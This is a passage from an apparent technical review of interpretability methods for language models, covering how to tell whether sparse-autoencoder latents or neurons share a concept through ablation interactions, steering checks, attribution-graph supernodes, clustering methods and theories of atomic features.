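About a fifth of the pairs with similar directions would therefore look unrelated in a co-firing test, but not all of these are shards. When Zhang and Wang also required the encoders to be clearly different, only about 3 or 4 per cent of redundant pairs qualified.

They then had a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the passages that most activated the latents in the separately firing pairs, without telling it which pairs had similar directions. It consistently described 15.8 per cent of the pairs with similar directions as two subclasses of one named category, compared with 3.3 per cent of a smaller set of control pairs. In one pair, one latent fired on "they" and the other on "he" and "she". More than half of the pairs had too little evidence to judge.

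### "The" and "whose"

Zhang and Wang tested the effects of one such pair directly. In an SAE with 65,536 latents for Pythia-160M, latent 41902 fires on "the" and latent 46571 on possessives, such as "whose" and the "'s" in "the committee's". The cosine similarity is 0.74 between their decoder directions and 0.21 between their encoder directions. Over 192 short passages, the first latent fired on 316 tokens, the second on 57, and both on only 7, a Jaccard overlap of 7/366, or about 0.02.

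To compare the two latents fairly, Zhang and Wang looked for contexts where neither was active. They wrote 20 unfinished phrases, such as "The campaign's central" and "Her stated", and dropped two because the possessive latent was already active at the last word. In the other 18, they added each latent's direction to the model's state at that word, scaled to about 5 per cent of the state's length, and measured the change in the logit of "aim".

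| | Latent for "the" | Latent for possessives |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in the logit of "aim" | +0.556 | +0.611 |
| Phrases on which the logit rose | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

The two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of 0.943. This comparison is narrower than the one at the start of this section, because each vector's 18 entries, one per phrase, all concern the same token. The latents could affect "aim" similarly but "policy" differently. Zhang and Wang also chose "aim" after an exploratory search, which makes similar effects on that token more likely. However, not every push of that size had the same effect. The pair raised the logit of "aim" by 0.47 more than two control latents that fired equally often but wrote in very different directions.

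The example shows that two latents that almost never fire together can still push the model towards at least one of the same tokens. It is less clear that they are one concept. A person can name "definite article" and "possessive" separately, but can also name "determiner", the grammatical class that contains both. Someone could reasonably treat the latents as interchangeable when steering the model towards a noun such as "aim", but not when labelling text, because a merged label would hide which kind of determiner was present.

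### Does one feature have one effect?

The cosine similarity between two features' effects is hard to interpret if each feature's effect varies with context. Hoang and colleagues measured this variation for SAE latents in the middle of Gemma-2-2B, using three dictionaries of about 65,000 latents each.

The researchers distinguished two kinds of latent. *Value-like* latents carry a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in. To find these, they used prompts such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of" and searched for latents that could change the model's answer to another country. *Pointer-like* latents support an operation whose result depends on the prompt, such as copying whichever word followed an earlier sequence. For these, they selected latents that were active on at least 90 per cent of examples in one of four tasks: copying, looking up a label, applying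 an invented rule and translating a word.

The researchers ablated each latent in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting logit vectors. If *n* is the number of contexts, the average agreement between a latent's effects in different contexts is:

$$C_j=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{c\neq c'}\cos\!\left(\Delta_j^{(c)},\Delta_j^{(c')}\right)$$

A value near 1 means removing the latent pushes the logits the same way every time. A low value can have several causes, so they also tested for other patterns, such as effects that vary within a few dimensions. The table counts value-like latents only if they have a measurable effect in at least eight contexts. A pointer-like latent selected for two tasks counts twice.

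| Latents | Number | One consistent direction | Variation in a few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 3 |
| Value-like, standard SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 |
| Value-like, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 424 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 530 |

Pointer-like latents were probably inconsistent because the right answer changes between prompts. A latent that helps the model copy a word should raise "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Unimportance does not explain the inconsistency, since ablating nine of these latents together in the TopK SAE cut accuracy on the label task from 100 per cent to 18.4 per cent. Ablating nine similarly active latents chosen at random left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

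The exact counts depend on cutoffs that Hoang and colleagues chose, and they studied only one layer of one model. A cosine over the whole vocabulary also includes thousands of tokens irrelevant to the task, which may make effects look less consistent than they are on the relevant ones. But consistent latents are so rare in their results that one logit vector is unlikely to summarize a typical latent's effect well.

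A comparison of two features should therefore use each feature's own consistency as a baseline. Let *C_AB* be the average cosine between A's effect in one context and B's effect in another. A simple correction is:

$$\frac{C_{AB}}{\sqrt{C_A\,C_B}}$$

With enough contexts, this estimates the cosine between A's and B's average directions of effect. If *C_A* is 0.4, *C_B* is 0.3 and *C_AB* is 0.32, the corrected value is 0.92, so the features are about as similar to each other as each is to itself, despite their low raw similarity. If *C_A* and *C_B* are both 0.9 and *C_AB* is 0.5, the corrected value is 0.56, even though the raw similarity is higher.

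The correction fails when a feature's effects have almost no average direction, as with many pointer-like latents. The researcher should then compare A and B within the same context. Two copying latents might both raise "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next, so their effects match in every prompt even though neither latent's effect is consistent across prompts. This comparison needs a control too, because when the model is confident, removing almost any important feature may lower the score of the same top token. A and B should agree clearly more than A does with unrelated features of similar strength.

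### When single ablations find nothing

All of these comparisons assume that removing a feature has an effect to measure. Suppose a model apologises whenever the contributions of A and B add up to at least 1, and each contributes 1:

| Removed | Total contribution | Does the model apologise? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes |
| B | 1 | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | No |

As with the redundant neurons that promote words after "an", single ablations would make both features look irrelevant. To catch such cases, the analyst needs a joint test. Let *E* be the amount of behaviour lost after an ablation. The interaction between A and B is:

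$$I(A,B)=E(A,B)-E(A)-E(B)$$

Here the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the contributions had to reach 2 for the model to apologize, removing either feature would stop the apology, and the interaction would be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The interaction is zero when the effect of removing both features equals the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

A positive interaction shows that each feature can compensate for the absence of the other, but not that they are one concept. For example, an upset customer and a late parcel are different concepts, but either might be enough to make a chatbot apologise. Conversely, two exact duplicates can have an interaction of zero if the researcher measures a logit to which each adds the same amount. The joint test prevents the researcher from dismissing features that matter, but deciding whether they do the same thing still requires comparing their logit vectors.

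*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that, in some layers, ablating the two main latents for French together damaged the model's predictions on French text by more than the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. On Spanish and Japanese text, the joint effect was about equal to the sum.

Ablating features together can also have less effect than the sum of their separate effects. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Ablating two related latents had about 0.74 times the summed effect of ablating each alone, and for three latents the ratio was 0.59. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy as well, although in the apology example the joint effect exceeds the sum. In Geneformer, the first ablation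 already causes much of the joint effect. The latents may carry overlapping information, or a later latent may need both of them, so that losing either one switches it off.

With more than two features, the analyst may have to test larger sets. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons in three small language models. For one question about *The Lion King*, the model had to identify the main character, Simba, to reach the answer, "Scar". When Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was "Simba", the model answered "Simba" instead. In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the activations of 4 of the 12 neurons was enough to change the answer.

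Yavuz repeated the test on other questions of this kind. When changing all 12 neurons switched the model's preference to the intermediate answer, changing either of two non-overlapping subsets was often enough to switch it too. This happened in 3 of 10 such cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B. Yet only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons had an interaction above the noise threshold. Most of the effects roughly added up, and different subsets worked because each could push the total past the point where the answer changes.

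Single effects are therefore often a useful first estimate. But in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) found that predictions ranked untested combinations better in all 18 settings when they included pairs of SAE latents as well as single ones. In one steering experiment, a measure of ranking accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.78.

Each extra feature doubles the number of subsets, so testing all of them soon becomes impossible. One shortcut is to remove a whole direction from the model's state, which removes the contributions of all features that write along it. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) recommends this for networks that spread a feature over many units, because ablating a single unit had a negligible effect. But because of superposition, removing a direction also removes part of any other feature that overlaps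 with it.

Another approach is to search for a set of features that changes behaviour in a chosen way, whatever their labels. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They looked for small sets of latents to swap so that GPT-2 Small would behave as if, for example, one of the names were different. They allowed the latents to differ between sentences, so they didn't have to assume that a concept always uses the same ones. This was useful because their SAEs tended to split two-way distinctions into many latents with no clear meaning.

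Joint ablation still underestimates a feature's role if the model compensates in other ways. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes how later layers of a language model compensate for an ablated layer, usually only in part. Removing every copy of a feature may therefore not reveal its full contribution to the final logits.

### Does steering create unusual states?

A common objection to all these tests is that they put the model into states it would never reach by itself. Two features might then appear to have the same effect only because both disturb the model in the same way. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common methods, including SAE reconstruction, shift a model's internal states away from their natural distribution. In their simplest example, the natural states fill a circle of radius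 *r*. Combining the horizontal position of one point on the edge with the vertical position of another can produce a point 1.41*r* from the centre, outside the circle.

Grant and colleagues call such a shift harmless if it doesn't affect later layers. They call it "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs, because the intervention can then produce the expected answer through the wrong mechanism.

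Strong steering can also break the model. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that suppressing one latent in Qwen3-1.7B left about 90 per cent of responses intact at strength 500, but only 29 per cent at strength 1,000. At the higher strength, suppressing any one of three different latents ruined the model's explanation of an engine. That shared effect was no evidence that the three latents represented the same concept.

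Even ablation can put a model in an unusual state. In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while Qwen3-0.6B chose between two possible capitals, and its preference for the right answer fell by 27 per cent. When Yavuz instead replaced the neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals, almost nothing changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so the neurons supplied a steady signal that the model relied on. There was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city.

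Researchers can, however, check for these problems by using small pushes and by replacing activations with values from natural inputs. The choice of replacement often matters little. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared setting groups of model components to zero with setting them to their average values, and the resulting drops in accuracy had correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. Yavuz's experiment shows that individual groups can still be exceptions.

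Researchers can also test whether an effect depends on abnormal activity later in the model. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways were silent on every ordinary test prompt, so they knew exactly which interventions depended on them. To identify those interventions, they reran the model while keeping each later neuron within the range it has when the model gives the same answer naturally. This worked better than measuring how far an altered state was from natural ones, which identified the interventions poorly. If the effect disappears when the neurons are kept in range, it probably came through an abnormal pathway.

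In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on such out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent for one method on a grammar task. That method searches for a direction that changes the answer, and the researchers had barred it from using the most likely directions. The objection seems to apply more to aggressive searches than to ordinary interventions. However, the check often misses abnormal combinations of activity in which every neuron stays within its usual range.

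Zhang and Wang gave the two determiner latents a small push, but only where both are normally inactive. To stay closer to the model's natural behaviour, a researcher could ablate the latent for "the" on its own 316 tokens and the possessive latent on its own 57. They could then compare the full logit vectors, using the consistency of each latent's own effects as the baseline.

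## Do later computations use the two features in the same way?

When a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the features that help raise the logit of "Austin" include some that represent Texas and others that promote the names of capital cities in general. A researcher who measured only that logit might conclude that they are equivalent, but the Texas features depend on the word "Dallas" and the others on the word "capital". To compare how the model uses two features, we have to compare the paths from the input through each feature to the output, as well as their effects on the output.

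### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrived at one next token on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the features active on them and the most likely next tokens. Its edges show how much each node contributed directly to a later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. A transcoder learns to reproduce what the MLP blocks compute, so its features can replace the neurons. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

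The strength of an edge is the earlier feature's activation times the weight that connects it to the later one. A feature with activation 3 and a connecting weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions, and it determines whether the feature fires. To make this sum exact, Ameisen and colleagues add "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder doesn't reproduce. They also hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from.

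Removing the least influential nodes typically makes a graph ten times smaller while losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour it explains. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

### Grouping features by hand

To make the graphs readable, researchers group features into *supernodes*. In one example, the model had to complete the acronym of a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group". Three features were active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different contexts or with different capitalisation. Only the word's initial D mattered for the acronym, and all three features had positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treated them as one unit.

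Feature splitting makes some grouping hard to avoid. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering decoder directions or the graph's connections, but no automatic method gave all the groups they needed. So they grouped features by judgement, generally looking for ones that promote one another and push later nodes in the same direction.

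*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the resulting diagram, the supernode "Dallas" leads to "Texas", "capital" leads to "say a capital", and both paths lead to "say Austin". The word "say" marks features that promote a word. The model also has a more direct path from "Dallas" to the answer.

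The researchers grouped the features first, then tested each group by pushing its activations below zero. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited the Texas features and switched on California features found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

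This is good evidence that "Texas" and "say a capital" have different roles. It is weaker evidence that all the features in a supernode share a role, because Lindsey and colleagues changed each supernode as a whole. A feature that did nothing, or something different, could have gone unnoticed. They also selected cases where the method worked, and report that it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

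Graphs that hold attention patterns fixed also miss how features affect those patterns. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model had picked that option. Other features, which fired on the correct answer, were crucial, apparently because they influence attention. Two features could therefore have the same edges in a graph and still differ in where they direct the model's attention. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns too.

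### Calculating whether two roles match

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced the hand grouping with a calculation. Their features were MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, though the method also works with other kinds of features.

For every neuron that matters on a prompt, they compute an *attribution profile*, which consists of two lists. The *input attribution* has one number for each token in the prompt, giving the part of the neuron's activation that came from that token. The *output contribution* has one number for each of the most likely next tokens, usually five, giving the amount the neuron added to that token's logit. If *f* is the neuron's activation, *xᵢ* the input from token *i* and *ℓⱼ* the logit of candidate *j*, the entries are:

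$$\text{input}_i=x_i\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\qquad\qquad \text{output}_j=f\,\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial f}$$

Each entry is a quantity multiplied by the rate at which a later quantity changes with it. If a neuron has activation 2 and the logit of "Austin" rises by 0.3 per unit of activation, the neuron contributes 0.6.

Arora and colleagues found that labeling a neuron by the text around the tokens where it fires, and by the tokens it directly promotes there, often misses part of its role. After the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens were increasingly insufficient to explain why a neuron fired. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position in the text.

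To compare neurons A and B on a prompt *c*, they calculate the cosine similarity of the two input attributions and, separately, of the two output contributions. They set negative values to zero, which gives *u_c* and *v_c*. They then take the harmonic mean of the two and average it over *C_AB*, the set of prompts whose graphs contain both neurons:

$$S_{AB}=\frac{1}{|C_{AB}|}\sum_{c\in C_{AB}}\frac{2\,u_c\,v_c}{u_c+v_c}$$

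Suppose two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of −0.5. The same words activate both, but they tend to push the candidate tokens in opposite directions. The ordinary mean is 0.2, the same as for a pair that scores 0.2 on both lists. The harmonic mean is 0, because the negative value is set to zero, which makes the numerator zero. The harmonic mean is also low when agreement is weak. If the output similarity were 0.1, the harmonic mean would be 0.18, while the ordinary mean would be 0.5.

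Real models contain features with shared causes and opposite effects. Lindsey and colleagues often saw late-layer features that fire just before a particular token and lower its logit, including one that lowers the logit of "Austin" when "Austin" is likely. A co-firing test could easily match this feature with the "say Austin" features. If a researcher then steered the merged group, the two effects would partly cancel.

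The last step is spectral clustering. It treats the neurons as a network in which more similar neurons have stronger links, and looks for a division into *k* groups that cuts as little total link strength as possible. It uses the whole table of similarities to give each neuron *k* coordinates, then groups neurons whose coordinates are close. Correcting for each neuron's total link strength helps keep the groups similar in size.

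Arora and colleagues used questions about state capitals to compare this method with simpler ones, which combine the two lists before comparing neurons. An "opposing pair" is two neurons in the same cluster whose contributions have opposite signs on every candidate token.

| Method | Opposing pairs with 16 clusters | Opposing pairs with 64 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| ADAG | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| ADAG with the ordinary mean, negative results set to zero | 1.3% | 0.5% |
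| K-means on joined lists | 14.4% | 10.3% |
| Ward clustering on joined lists | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering on joined lists | 20.2% | 22.5% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from comparing the two lists separately, since the version with the ordinary mean also has few opposing pairs. The simpler methods also produced clusters of very unequal size.

A low share of opposing pairs doesn't show that the clusters are right in other respects, because Arora and colleagues designed the score to avoid such pairs. They report silhouette scores, which range from −1 to 1 and are high when neurons are much more similar to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. ADAG scored only 0.07 with 16 clusters and 0.19 with 64, so the clusters are poorly separated. The researchers also chose the number of clusters by hand, using 64 for state capitals and 20 for prompts about medication.

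### What an attribution profile leaves out

One of the 64 clusters has the label "Dallas Texas". Removing it cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5 to 52.7 per cent, so it matters to the answer. But Lindsey and colleagues had separate supernodes for Dallas and Texas, and the link from Dallas to Texas was their main evidence that the model reasons in two steps.

A likely reason for the merger is that an attribution profile records where a route starts and ends but not the steps in between. Neurons for Dallas and neurons for Texas both trace back to the word "Dallas", and both contribute to the output "Austin". Their profiles can therefore look alike even if the Dallas neurons activate the Texas neurons.

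Adding a question about Houston wouldn't lower the similarity score of such a pair. The Texas neuron would appear in the new graph but the Dallas neuron probably would not, so the prompt would not belong to *C_AB*. The score excludes all prompts where only one of the two neurons matters. If the two never appear in the same graph, their score is 0, however similar their roles are. The direct comparison would therefore miss two "say during" features that work on different prompts, though spectral clustering can still group them if both resemble a third neuron.

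A researcher could reduce both problems by including each neuron's edges to intermediate features in its profile, and by reporting how often one neuron appears without the other. Arora and colleagues note that their method can accommodate more lists.

### Grouping by description

Another approach is to have a language model sort the features. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used GPT-5 mini to describe each feature in graphs for Gemma-2-2B, based on five passages where the feature fired and the tokens it promoted or suppressed. GPT-5 mini then sorted the 50 most influential features into supernodes, assigned the rest in batches, and merged or dropped groups. Its instructions were to keep "say X" features separate from features for X itself.

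On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the automatic groups were about as coherent as the human ones. In one test, a language model had to match a supernode's description to one of ten feature descriptions. It was right 80.8 per cent of the time for automatic groups made from the 50 most influential features, and 66.6 per cent for human groups. When it had to pick out matching passages instead, the scores were almost equal. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing these supernodes generally made the right answer less likely.

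The method grouped 60.2 per cent of transcoder features but only 21.6 per cent of neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons lack a clean concept. However, the neuron graphs were much larger, with about 148 nodes on average compared with 45, so they may have included more neurons of little relevance. GPT-5 mini was told to leave out features unrelated to the prompt, so it could have left out neurons that have a clear function unrelated to state capitals. The method grouped slightly more neurons per graph (32) than transcoder features (27).

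Patel and colleagues' results on arithmetic show that a group's coherence can reveal little about its role. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers along parallel paths, one for the last digit and one for the approximate size of the sum. Patel and colleagues ran their method on about 200 addition problems, and only 12 of the 1,885 resulting supernodes had names that described a step in the calculation. Most had names such as "plus signs" or "digit tokens". Yet the groups were coherent enough that a language model could pick the right member from ten candidates 87 per cent of the time. The method doesn't use the edges of the graph, so it groups features by what they seem to mean, and features with similar meanings may play different roles in the computation.

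### Grouping by probe prompts

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, grouped features by how they respond when the prompt changes. For the Dallas prompt, they had a language model write five related sentences, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin", and recorded where each feature fired most strongly in each. One feature peaked on "is" in the original prompt and looked like a feature for that word. In the other sentences it also peaked on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so they classified it as "say capital".

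Fixed rules give each feature one of four roles. A feature may respond to one word, respond to a family of related words, fire diffusely across a sentence, or promote a word that is about to appear. Features with the same role and name form a supernode.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by swapping one state for another, as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Texas and California. They suppressed the features for the original state and amplified those for Texas, then checked whether the model answered "Austin". With their own Texas groups, this worked for 40 of the 49 other states. It worked for 38 with human-made groups and for none with random features. Amplifying the features with the most influence in the graph, regardless of their labels, worked for at most 6.

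For each pair of states, Birardi and Paulo counted the best result from several combinations of groups and steering strengths, which raises the success rate. The random features had the same advantage, so this can't explain the difference. A bigger limitation is that very different groupings can pass the test. The automatic method put 458 features into eight supernodes, while the person put 21 into five. Success therefore shows that a group contains enough of the right features, but not that every member belongs there.

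The swaps also provide evidence against merging Dallas with Texas. Across all pairs of states, at a fixed strength, changing only the city features worked 8.3 per cent of the time, and changing only the state features worked 24.1 per cent of the time. Changing the state and capital features together worked 43.6 per cent of the time, but adding the city features reduced this to 31.5 per cent. These results show that city and state features can play different roles in the same kind of question. However, they are for Gemma-2-2B, so they don't show that the "Dallas Texas" cluster in Llama is a mistake.

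### A role depends on the prompts

All these methods test a feature's role on a particular set of prompts, so two features that have the same role in one task may need to be separated in another. The three "Digital" features are interchangeable when the task requires only a first letter. Their different responses to capitalisation could matter if the task were to copy the title exactly. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues included a feature for Texas law and government in their "Texas" supernode. The feature's legal side is irrelevant to naming the capital of Texas but could be important in a question about the state's courts. Birardi and Paulo accept this limit and claim only that a feature's meaning is clear enough within the family of prompts they study.

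Roles can change even within one family of prompts. Arora and colleagues removed the same clusters on three questions about state capitals. Removing clusters for unrelated states had little effect, and the first row of the table gives the approximate probabilities from those removals.

| Cluster removed | Probability of "Austin" | Probability of "Sacramento" | Probability of "Atlanta" |
|---|---|---|---|
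| Clusters for unrelated states | 96–97% | 93% | 34% |
| "State name bias" | 94.1% | 74.2% | 43.6% |
| "Capital city initiation" | 87.9% | 93.8% | 15.9% |
| "Not southern capitals" | 98.4% | Not in the graph | 26.6% |

Removing "state name bias" made "Sacramento" less likely but "Atlanta" more likely. Removing "not southern capitals" made "Austin" slightly more likely, as the label suggests, but made "Atlanta", also a southern capital, less likely. Some of the variation may arise because different members of a cluster are active on different prompts, which would be a reason not to treat them as interchangeable.

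A researcher should calculate the similarity score separately for each task. Pooling prompts from several tasks can hide differences between the tasks, just as pooling old and new text hid differences in the co-firing scores.

A stricter test is to substitute one feature for the other. Suppose that on questions about capitals, removing one unit of feature A and adding 1.5 units of feature B leaves the logits almost unchanged. The researcher would then make the same exchange on questions about courts. If the logits again stay almost the same, the features are interchangeable on both tasks. If the logits change much more than before, the merger is justified only for questions about capitals. Making the same exchange with unrelated features of similar strength would show how much change to expect when the features have different roles.

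Researchers can test whole supernodes in a similar way, since Birardi and Paulo's swaps work with any method of grouping. They could take the Texas and California groups found using questions about capitals and swap them in questions about each state's governor. If the swap changes the capital but not the governor, the groups may be missing features that the model uses for governors, or may consist largely of features specific to capitals. Testing the members separately on both kinds of question would help show which explanation is right.

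## Is there a correct number of concepts to find?

The number of latents for a concept changes with the size of the dictionary, and two features that play the same role on some prompts can play different roles on others. Perhaps no list of a model's features is the right one, and researchers should choose a dictionary to suit the task, or perhaps a right list exists and most dictionaries are too small or too restricted to show it. If the model has a fixed set of features, merging two of them misdescribes the model, but otherwise a merger can only be judged by how useful it is.

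### Swapping latents between dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tested whether SAEs find "canonical" units. Canonical units would be unique (every good SAE finds the same ones), complete (none is missing) and atomic (none breaks down into smaller ones). The researchers trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 Small.

To test whether a smaller dictionary was complete, researchers copied latents into it from a larger one, which they call stitching, and measured the change in reconstruction error. Suppose the model's state contains 4 units of some direction. If no latent in the small dictionary writes that direction, adding one that does removes a squared error of 16. If an old latent already writes it, the new one writes it again, so the reconstruction overshoots by 4 units and the squared error rises by 16. A copied latent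 that raises the error is therefore redundant, and the researchers could swap it in for the old latents it resembled.

Latents with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error when added to it, while closer ones tended to raise it. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these fired on "make sure" and had a similarity of only about 0.3 to its nearest counterpart. Adding all the unmatched latents cut the error by almost 10 per cent, so the smallest dictionary lacked some information altogether. In Gemma 2 2B, the boundary between new and redundant latents was closer to 0.4, so a cutoff that works for one model can fail for another.

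To test whether latents are atomic, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a dictionary with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" rewrote each direction as a sum of about four directions from a set of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time when it saw only the descriptions of that latent's parts. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

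However, the meta-SAE accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. The remainder could include a component specific to Einstein, which would be a reason to keep "Einstein" as a separate unit. It could also be detail that so few parts cannot capture.

The researchers advise trying SAEs of several sizes and keeping the one that suits the task. When they used single latents to identify known concepts, such as the sentiment of a product review, the best size varied between datasets. They conclude that no single size of SAE finds canonical units, but leave open whether such units exist.

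### Changing only the random seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

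SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42 per cent of their latents in Pythia-160M, where each had about 32,000, but only 30 per cent in Llama 3 8B, where each had about 131,000. Training more SAEs slowly increased the share of latents with a match. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents had clear meanings. One fired on "the" and other common words in legal language, and its description scored 0.91 out of 1 at predicting when it fired. The nearest latent in the second SAE responded to punctuation and short linking words. An analyst who had trained only that SAE would have had no legal latent to compare with others.

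Overlap fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the dictionary size or the number of active latents, and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with a sparsity penalty than for those with a cap on active latents. This may explain why the stitching experiments, which used small dictionaries with a penalty, matched 94 per cent of latents between SAEs of the same size. Those experiments also used a looser criterion for a match, since they ignored the encoders.

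Two SAEs can have a low overlap and still capture the same information. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional space with latents along the three axes, and another uses the perpendicular unit vectors (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). Both sets span the same space, but the highest cosine similarity between latents from different sets is 0.67, so none would count as shared under a cutoff of 0.7.

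*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how likely each latent was to reappear when training was repeated with a new random seed. The unstable latents were not individually reproducible, but they concentrated in reproducible subspaces. Most of them responded to rare surface forms of text, and each had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. The stable latents carried most of the signal. Counting latents therefore gives a less stable answer than measuring the space they cover.

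### What atomic features would be

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, three Cornell researchers argue that such disagreements are compatible with a single correct list. Their theory starts from one postulate. For every input *x*, the model's internal state *f*(*x*) is a sum of a few directions from a fixed set:

$$f(x)=Az(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{M}z_i(x)\,a_i$$

The columns *aᵢ* of the matrix *A* are the directions of *M* atomic features, and *zᵢ*(*x*) is the strength of feature *i*. Strengths are never negative, and at most *K* are above zero on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that, for some positive constant *γ* and every list *v* with at most 2*K* non-zero entries:

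$$\lVert Av\rVert_2\ge\gamma\lVert v\rVert_2$$

Two lists of *K* active features differ in at most 2*K* entries, so this condition ensures that different lists produce different states. In principle, one can then read the atoms back from the state.

Now suppose a rival dictionary *B* has *m* features, uses at most *k* at a time, meets the same condition and describes every state exactly, so that *f*(*x*) = *Bu*(*x*). The paper proves that the rival must be the atomic dictionary with its features renumbered if any of the following holds:

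- *m* = *M* and *k* = *K*
- *k* < *K*
- *m* < *M* and *k* < 2*K*

A renumbered copy has the same *M* and *K*, so the last two cases cannot occur. No exact dictionary can use fewer active features than the atomic one, and any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least twice as many.

The proof requires every combination of *K* atoms to occur, with strengths that vary freely. The stitching paper illustrates why with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary could have six latents, two of them active on a blue square, or nine latents, one for each coloured shape, with only one active. If "blue" and "square" are simply present or absent, both dictionaries are exact and the nine-latent one is sparser. If their strengths vary independently, the states for blue squares spread over a plane, which a single "blue square" direction cannot cover, so the theorem rules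 out the nine-latent dictionary.

Whether a model's features are really this free is an empirical question. Parents and children are an obvious exception, because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". For a parent *i* and child *j*, and any *λ* ≥ 0:

$$z_ia_i+z_ja_j=(z_i+\lambda z_j)\,a_i+z_j\,(a_j-\lambda a_i)$$

Both sides describe the same state, but the child's direction differs between them. The features still fire on the same inputs, so in these cases the theory can determine when a feature fires but not its direction. An analyst who compares parents and children by cosine similarity may be measuring something that has no correct value.

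### Which atoms does a small dictionary find?

Real dictionaries are probably smaller than *M*, and their reconstructions are only approximate. The paper's "recovery principle" says that they should still find the most common atoms. Let *pᵢ* be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active, and *T*(*m*) the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the *m* most common. A dictionary of size *m* that allows *K* active latents and comes within a constant factor of the best possible error will recover every atom for which:

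$$p_i\ge C\,T(m)$$

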